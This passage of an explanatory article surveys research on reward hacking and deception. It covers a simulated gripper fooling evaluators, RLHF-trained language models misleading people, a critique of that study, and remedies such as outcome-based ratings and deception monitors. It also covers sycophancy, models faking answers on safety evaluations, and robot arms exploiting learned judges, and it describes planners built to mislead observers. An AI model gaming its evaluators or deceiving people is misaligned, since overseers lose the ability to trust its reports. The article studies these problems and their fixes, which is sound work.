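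If a second camera at the side of the table reveals the gap in 95 per cent of the blocked views, but also makes one real grasp in ten look doubtful, blocking looks like a grasp from both cameras in 0.9 × 0.05, or 4.5 per cent, of clips. Grasping does so in 0.4 × 0.9, or 36 per cent. Grasping now gets about 66 per cent of the votes, although neither the arm nor the learning algorithm has changed. Even a much worse second camera would reverse the ranking, as long as it revealed the gap in more than 60 per cent of the blocked views. OpenAI's white lines presumably worked in a similar way.

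Warning the evaluator would help much less than adding a camera. If an evaluator with one camera learns of the trick and believes that only half of all apparent grasps are real, the apparent value of blocking falls from 0.9 to 0.45 and that of grasping from 0.4 to 0.2, so blocking still scores higher. Suspicion helps in the first software example because a silent log looks different from a successful installation, but a blocked view and a real grasp look the same through one camera.

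The result also depends on how well the arm can grasp. If it could learn to succeed 95 per cent of the time, grasping would look better than blocking even with one camera, and the theorem would not apply. The arm might still get stuck on blocking while it was learning, much as the Lego arm could get stuck on flipping the brick. OpenAI doesn't report whether its arm could have learned to grasp reliably under the original camera, so the gripper's behaviour may be an example of the theorem or just the result of incomplete training.

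### Giving credit for what the evaluator thought happened

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest changing how the system interprets evaluators' votes rather than improving their view, as a second camera does. Their first example is the gripper, which they describe as a robot hand "in a simulation" that evaluators sometimes believed was grasping the ball. If the system has information that an evaluator who approved of a blocked view believed the ball was in the hand, it can credit grasping instead of blocking.

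But the votes may not contain enough information. An evaluator who takes every blocked view for a grasp never knowingly judges a blocked view, so it's impossible to tell from the votes how they would judge one. Lang and colleagues had already shown that this kind of ambiguity can remain even if the system knows the evaluator's beliefs exactly. They tested training that takes those beliefs into account on four versions of the software examples, with artificial evaluators. It found the best policy in three, while ordinary training failed in all four. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the votes had left the ambiguity unresolved.

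Lang and Forré reduce the ambiguity by assuming that people judge a few general features of an attempt, such as whether the ball is in the hand. An attempt that only blocks the view lacks that feature, so the system can mark it down even if nobody voted against it. But something still has to detect whether the ball is in the hand, and in a simulator, a program that could do this could also have supplied the reward without any votes. The proposal makes more sense for tasks where no one can write such a program. For those, Lang and Forré suggest adapting large pretrained models to represent the features, but their paper is theoretical and they leave practical testing to later work.

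Sometimes the reward model also lacks information. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) shows that a reward model that uses only the current observation can't distinguish situations that look alike, and proposes estimating the hidden situation from the recorded history. OpenAI's reward model probably did have the positions of the hand and the ball, so it could have distinguished blocking from grasping, but the votes didn't train it to.

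### People with three minutes to check an answer

The best-known experiment with real evaluators uses language models instead of robots. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. Christiano and colleagues' procedure is one form of RLHF.

In the first task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which option was right. They could consult the passage, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take most people well over ten minutes to read. In the second task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program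 was correct. They could run it and write their own tests. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

The researchers trained two models for the first task, one with a reward model based on people's judgements of similar answers and the other with a general reward model based on users' choices between chatbots. For programming, the reward formula imitated a hurried human tester by running only the two simplest tests for each problem.

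| Training | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the models were trained, people approved of their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the outputs were hardly more accurate. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this, because evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the training, and those checking programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work.

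The wrong answers had become more persuasive. The trained question-answering models made up more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. The wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. Wen and colleagues also rewarded other models for being correct. When those models were wrong, they misled people much less often, which suggests that the flawed reward, not just the extra training, made the wrong answers more persuasive.

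### Did the training leave any honest way to succeed?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll wanted to build on this experiment but found problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. During training, the program had cut the passages down to a few hundred tokens. They had another language model, GPT-4o, check the shortened passages, and it judged that 88.6 per cent of those in the training set no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't receive the passage at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the story.

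They reran the version with the general reward model, giving both models the full passages. They also used a newer language model and told it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed around 50. In another run, they removed the full passages but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return.

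Chandna and colleagues write that the missing information was entirely responsible for the reward hacking, but in that last run the information was missing and the reward hacking had disappeared. The new model or the new instructions must have made a difference too. They also reran only one of the three versions and did not repeat the tests with people. They don't dispute that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, but they do dispute that this experiment shows how often it happens in ordinary training.

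Wen and colleagues replied in the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text, and that many developers also have to shorten texts. They still call the misleading behaviour unintended, meaning that the researchers did not intend it. The dispute is about whether the researchers built the result into the experiment. Neither side claims to have shown that the models meant to mislead anyone.

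The critique makes the experiment much weaker evidence about ordinary language models, but in one way it makes the experiment more like the gripper case. A model that can't see the story can rarely work out the right answer, just as the arm in the invented example can rarely grasp the ball. If the judge can't see the decisive evidence either, looking right is the easiest thing left to learn. The evaluators' error rates still measure how people judged the models this training produced.

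### Letting evaluators see the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a remedy that shows the evaluator a later moment, rather than another angle as a second camera would. They trained shopping assistants that could see a table of product features hidden from the customer. One assistant learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after a simulated outcome, such as finding out whether the new television had the required resolution. A language model played the customer during training, and 200 people took part in the final study.

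| Assistant trained on | Rating straight after the chat (out of 5) | Rating after the outcome | True benefit (−1 to 1) | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first column shows almost no difference between the two assistants, so someone who collected only immediate ratings would have thought them equally good. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar split between satisfaction and honesty. After RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80 per cent of a model's answers the top rating, but all four kinds of misleading language the study measured, including unverified claims, became more common.

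The equivalent for the gripper would be to raise the hand a few centimetres at the end of every clip. The ball would either rise with the hand or stay on the table, and the evaluator could see which from almost any angle.

Extra information can also make evaluators worse if it comes from the system they are judging. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that people accepted more of a language model's answers as correct when they could read its reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. Accepted answers were least often wrong when the explanation gave points both for and against the answer. A second camera doesn't have this problem, because the policy can affect what the camera shows only by moving the arm.

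Showing evaluators more of the same view may not help either. *OSReward* (2026) tested automated judges that decide from the last few screenshots whether an AI agent has finished a task on a computer. On one set of tasks, 88 per cent of the judges' mistakes were approvals of failed attempts, and their accuracy fell from 76 to 57 per cent on tasks of more than 16 steps. In a separate comparison, varying the number of final screenshots from one to 16 made no consistent difference. These judges are programs, so their mistakes don't necessarily give anyone a false belief, but an agent that learned from their verdicts would have many mistakes to exploit.

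Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, add a second language model, the monitor, which reads the complete record of what an agent did and earns reward for pointing out deception. A verifier checks each accusation, and if it upholds one, the agent loses reward. In the invented gripper example, blocking the view earned 0.9 and grasping 0.4, so an average penalty of more than 0.5 for blocking the view would make grasping earn more reward. Li and colleagues prove that the agent's best choice is to behave honestly if the penalties are large enough and the verifier's errors small enough. They report that, in tests with small language models, their method reduced deception by 26 per cent more than the strongest alternative. The method needs a complete record, which OpenAI's simulator could have supplied.

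### What researchers can see inside a language model

None of these experiments requires a model that intends to mislead anyone. Researchers looking for evidence of such intent can now read the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer, and can trace which internal components affect the answer. OpenAI published neither kind of evidence for the gripper.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) examines sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user even when the user is wrong. It reports that models use many of the same attention heads, components that pass information between words, when they lie and when they agree with a false claim. Meta's retraining of one of its Llama models made sycophantic agreement about ten times rarer, but the share of heads used for both barely changed. Removing the shared signal had an effect of 27 percentage points in the retrained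 model, compared with 10.5 before retraining. The retraining had apparently changed what the model did with the signal without removing it.

This is better evidence about knowledge than about purpose. If the interpretation is right, the model has some internal sign that the claim is false when it agrees with it, which comes close to meeting the knowledge condition in the traditional definition of deception. But it doesn't show that the model agrees to give the user a false belief. A shop assistant may know that a coat doesn't suit a customer and say "lovely" out of habit, without caring whether the customer believes it.

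Wen and colleagues also tested whether a probe of a model's internal state could detect flawed programs. It was almost perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write such programs when it saw a certain trigger, but little better than guessing on the team's own models. Those models may have had no internal sign that their programs were wrong, or the probe may have measured the wrong sign.

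Models that write out their reasoning could state a motive there, but they don't seem to be more dishonest than other models. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) compared four models that reason before answering with four that don't. The reasoning models faked 3.6 per cent of their answers and the others 5.5 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. A comparison of six other models found no sign that training on preferences consistently increased faking. With so few models, neither comparison rules out a real effect. Li and colleagues cite other studies that report language models covertly working against human oversight, so the evidence for intention is stronger for some of these systems than for the gripper.

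The argument about rewards carries over to the gripper, because it applies to anything that learns from an evaluator who can't tell success from failure. The evidence from inside language models doesn't carry over, because these models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, much of it about what people believe and how they lie to each other. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* found some of the shared heads even in a small model that had not yet been trained to be a helpful assistant. The gripper's policy was probably a small network that started from random values, with no earlier training that could have taught it the idea of a person watching.

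## What physical robots have been shown to do

Researchers have programmed some physical robots with a model of whoever is watching them. These robots can mislead an observer on purpose, at least in the sense that a person programmed that purpose. Whether training has led a physical robot to mislead anyone is a separate question, and the closest evidence comes from robot arms that learn from an automated system that judges whether they succeeded.

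### A false trail for another robot

In *Acting Deceptively*, Wagner and Arkin (2011) had two small wheeled robots play hide-and-seek at Georgia Tech. The hider could go left, right or to the centre. Coloured markers stood along the routes, and the hider usually knocked over one or more as it passed, leaving a trail. To deceive the seeker, the hider drove towards one place until it had passed the markers, then turned off to another.

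The program first determines whether the situation calls for deception, using a table of what each robot gains or loses for every pair of actions. Finding the hider is worth 10 to the seeker and −10 to the hider, and a failed search reverses the signs. The program uses the table to calculate how much the hider's result depends on the seeker's choice, and how far the two robots' interests agree. In Wagner and Arkin's examples, deception is warranted if the first number is above 0.49 and the second is below −0.33. A purely competitive game scores 0.5 and −1 and meets both conditions, while a cooperative one scores 0.5 and +1 and fails the second.

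The program then chooses a false signal:

1. It finds the seeker's action that would hurt the hider most, which is searching the place where the hider is going.
2. It draws up a second table, the one it wants the seeker to believe, by subtracting 20 from the seeker's payoff for that search and adding 20 for the other searches.
3. For each signal it could send, it predicts how the seeker would value its options after seeing that signal.
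4. It sends the signal whose predicted effect is closest to the second table, and the robot hides.

The third step needs a model of the seeker. Wagner and Arkin used a Bayesian network, here a set of probabilities linking each hiding place to each marker. Each robot collected its own data by driving to every hiding place ten times. On the seeker's trips, the red marker fell five times on the way to the centre, once on the way to the left and never on the way to the right. Based on these counts and its data for the blue and green markers, a seeker that finds only the red marker down should calculate a 94 per cent probability that the hider is in the centre. To mislead the seeker, a hider going to the left should therefore knock over only the red marker.

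The deception worked in 15 of 20 trials. That total is weak evidence on its own, because a seeker choosing at random would miss two times in three, and would miss at least 15 times out of 20 in about 30 per cent of such experiments. The 13 trials in which the hider left the intended trail are more convincing. The seeker went to the wrong place in all of them, which would happen about once in 200 tries if it searched at random. All five failures came in the other seven trials, when the hider knocked over the wrong markers.

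A simulated version of the game tested how much the hider benefited from knowing about the seeker's sensors. The hider escaped 78 per cent of the time when it knew nothing about them and 95 per cent when it knew everything. Seekers with no sensors, which could only guess, missed the hider about 66 per cent of the time.

In both versions the victim was another robot. Wagner and Arkin explain their theory with the example of a robot at a military base hiding from attacking soldiers, and the human victim comes from that example. R&D World's *Robots Capable of Deceptive Behavior* (2010) opens with it, stating that "a robot deceives an enemy soldier" and calling this the scenario of the experiment. The article later correctly describes two robots and a row of markers, but anyone who read only the opening would think a real robot had tricked a person. IEEE Spectrum's *Robots Learn Deceptive Behaviors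 from Squirrels* avoids this problem by saying that the false communication went to another robot.

### An arm that seems to want the other bottle

The experiments in *Deceptive robot motion* (Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2015) did deceive people. A robot arm reaches for one of two bottles on a table while a person tries to tell which one it will take. Only two of the seven studies used the physical arm. Four used a simple robot character on a screen, and one recorded how people move their own arms when asked to deceive.

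The planner assumes that observers expect efficient movement. If an arm starts out to the left, people will guess the left bottle, since going left would be a wasteful way to reach the right one. For each possible goal G, the planner estimates the probability that an observer would infer it as proportional to

P(G) × exp(−C − V(Q)) / exp(−V(S)).

P(G) is how likely the goal G seemed before the arm moved. C is the cost of the movement so far, from the start S to the current position Q, and V is the lowest cost of reaching G from a given position. The cost depends on the arm's squared speed, added up over the movement.

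Suppose, using invented numbers, that the arm is equally likely to be reaching for either bottle and that reaching either one directly takes 10 units of effort. The arm uses 4 units moving left, and would then need 6 more to reach the left bottle or 8 more to reach the right one. The total for the left bottle is still 10, the same as for a direct movement, but the total for the right bottle is now 12. The estimated probability that the arm is reaching for the right bottle falls from 50 per cent to about 12 per cent.

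When the arm's true goal is the bottle on the right, the planner starts with the direct path and keeps adjusting it to minimize the probability of that goal, added up over the whole movement. The resulting path heads toward the left bottle and turns to the right one late. Most people who drew deceptive paths for the on-screen robot chose much the same feint.

Dragan and colleagues tested the arm with 120 people recruited online. Each person judged either the deceptive movement or a direct one, at one of three moments during the movement. The deceptive movement led to far more wrong guesses, and the reported test statistic implies that the type of movement accounted for a little over half of the variation in people's answers. When the arm finally turned, some participants explained the turn away. One thought it was going for the left bottle "and just trying to get the correct angle and hand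 opening".

Twelve other people played against the arm in person and tried to snatch the bottle before the arm reached it. After two practice rounds in which it moved directly, the arm feinted. The players then rated it a better adversary than before and trusted it less. Seven thought it had deceived them intentionally. Of the other five, three thought the arm had to move like that for mechanical reasons, and two attributed the feint to a programmer.

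The feint also works less well when repeated. In an on-screen study with six rounds, it fooled everyone who saw it in the first round but was much less effective by the last. When there are only two goals, people can infer the right one from a robot that always points to the wrong one.

These are much clearer cases of deception than the gripper, because the robots were programmed to mislead an observer. The arm's planner minimises the probability that a person will guess correctly. Without the model of the observer, the planner would produce the direct path, and nothing would lead the hide-and-seek robot to leave a false trail. Nobody has found anything comparable in the gripper, whose reward was meant to measure grasping. Many definitions of deception require intention, and it is open to question whether that intention belonged to these robots or to their programmers. Either way, researchers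 chose deception as the goal, so neither experiment suggests that a robot would arrive at it unprompted.

### Arms that learn from an automated judge

A physical arm can't read a brick's position from a simulator, which may be why Popov and colleagues gave so few details of their initial hardware experiments. One solution is to train a network to detect success from camera images and use its output as the reward. The network may then classify some failures as successes, and the arm can learn to produce those failures.

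*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes how this happens with a classifier, a network that estimates the probability that an image shows a finished task. The classifier learns from example images, but as the arm practises, it soon produces scenes unlike any of them. If the classifier wrongly gives one of these scenes a high probability of success, the arm gets a high reward and learns to produce that scene again.

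Singh and colleagues combined two remedies. The first treats the scenes that the arm reaches during practice as examples of failure, so that the classifier keeps learning from the arm's latest behaviour. The second has a person label a few images. At regular intervals, the system looks through the images collected since the last question and picks the one that the classifier rates most likely to show a success, and the person says whether it does. This choice makes sense because only an image that the classifier labels a success can be a false positive.

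They tested the remedies on a real Sawyer arm, with 80 example images of success for each task and ten trials of each trained policy:

| Task | Plain classifier | Practice scenes as failures | Questions to a person | Both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Draping a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Putting a book on a shelf | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

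The person answered only 25 questions for the mug, 50 for the cloth and 75 for the book, and training took between 90 minutes and four hours. The percentages are the arm's success rates at the task, not the classifier's error rates. We would expect the zeros in the first column if the arm had exploited the classifier, but they don't prove that it did, since an arm can also fail because it hasn't learned anything.

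The questions correct only mistakes that a person can see, so they would not have helped OpenAI's evaluators. The repeated feedback in Christiano and colleagues' method has the same limit.

### Judges that can read the instruction

More recent judges are vision-language models, which take images and a written instruction, so they don't need a new classifier for every task. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, tested 22 of them on 2,831 recordings of real robots and found none that did well across all tasks. They then trained their own judge on recordings that included artificial failures, made by pairing videos of successes with the wrong instruction or cutting them off early. When used to train a real robot, it gave better results than Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 but worse results than rewards from people.

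Other researchers have tried to make such judges stricter. According to *VLAW* (2026), a model that only answered yes or no passed too many failed attempts, and accepting a "yes" only when the model gave it a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced these errors. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a judge trained on many mismatched and unsuccessful examples. Real robots learning from this judge improved from about 30 to about 90 per cent success on four tasks within 200 attempts, so a learned judge can evidently be good enough to teach a physical robot.

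Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) report in *SOLE-R1* that when general models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro judge success and supply the reward, policies quickly find behaviour that the models wrongly rate as successful. They attribute this partly to the models judging poorly when they can't see everything, a problem the gripper's evaluators also had. Their own judge reasons in words about what has changed from one moment to the next, and its training videos include real recordings with sections played backwards, so that it learns to recognise lost progress. Robots that started from random movements learned 24 of 40 tasks with it, against fewer than ten with the other judges. Most of this evidence comes from four simulators, and the experiments on a real robot were single runs.

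### The wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed evidence of exploitation on hardware in *CriticHack*. They trained a policy in simulation to open the middle one of several drawers, using rewards from a vision-language judge called Robometer, and then ran it on a real Franka arm without further training. For comparison, they trained other policies on the simulator's own record of whether the right drawer had opened. Each row below is based on 120 trials with the real arm.

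| Training | Opened the right drawer | Opened the wrong drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Rewards from Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Rewards from the simulator's record | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Rewards from Robometer, with other drawers reset | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Training with Robometer raised the arm's success rate but also made it almost three times as likely to open the wrong drawer, which someone checking only the success rate would have missed. The gap of 14.2 percentage points between Robometer and the simulator's record is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from about 4 to 25, but the same pattern appeared in the much larger simulated tests.

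Robometer did not even have to prefer the wrong drawer. In simulation, it gave successful attempts by the untrained policy an average score of 0.64, attempts that opened the wrong drawer 0.61, and all attempts together 0.32, because most of them achieved very little. Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that rewards high scores but penalises moving too far from the original policy. The best policy under those conditions multiplies the original probability of each attempt by

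exp(r/β),

where r is the attempt's score and β sets the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. When the penalty is strong, any kind of attempt that scores above average becomes more common.

A rough calculation shows how training can make both successes and wrong-drawer openings more common. Before training, 17 per cent of simulated attempts succeeded, 14 per cent opened the wrong drawer and 69 per cent did neither. For the overall average score to be 0.32, that last group must have had an average score of about 0.18. If every attempt scored the average for its kind and β were 0.5, the shares would become roughly 30 per cent successes, 23 per cent wrong drawers and 47 per cent neither. In the actual simulated training, successes rose to about 27 per cent and wrong drawers to 25 per cent.

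The usual test of a judge misses this because it groups all kinds of failure together. Given one success and one failure at random, Robometer scored the success higher 85 per cent of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, that fell to 54 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

The remedy in the table's last row uses the simulator. After each attempt, the program puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, redraws the pictures and has Robometer score the new ones. An arm that opened the wrong drawer then appears to have done nothing. Luo and colleagues also propose sorting the untrained policy's attempts by outcome before training, to see whether the wrong-object failures score higher than the attempts they would replace. This check correctly predicted the result in all nine of their main studies. Without a simulator, a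 person can sort the attempts from video, provided the video shows what happened.

This case shares something with each of the two from 2017. As with the gripper, the judge worked from pictures and accepted something that only looked like success. But the judge was a program, and a person watching the same video could have seen at once that the wrong drawer was open, just as anyone could see that the Lego brick was upside down. The arm also learned the behavior in simulation and only carried it out on hardware.

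Robots have evolved to mislead other robots without anyone programming them to. Wagner and Arkin describe a 2007 study by Floreano and colleagues, who used both simulations and real robots and let the robots' signals evolve over generations. When selection favoured individual robots over whole colonies, and the robots in a colony were genetically dissimilar, some evolved to signal that they were near food when they weren't. None of these studies documents a physical robot learning to mislead a human evaluator without being designed to.
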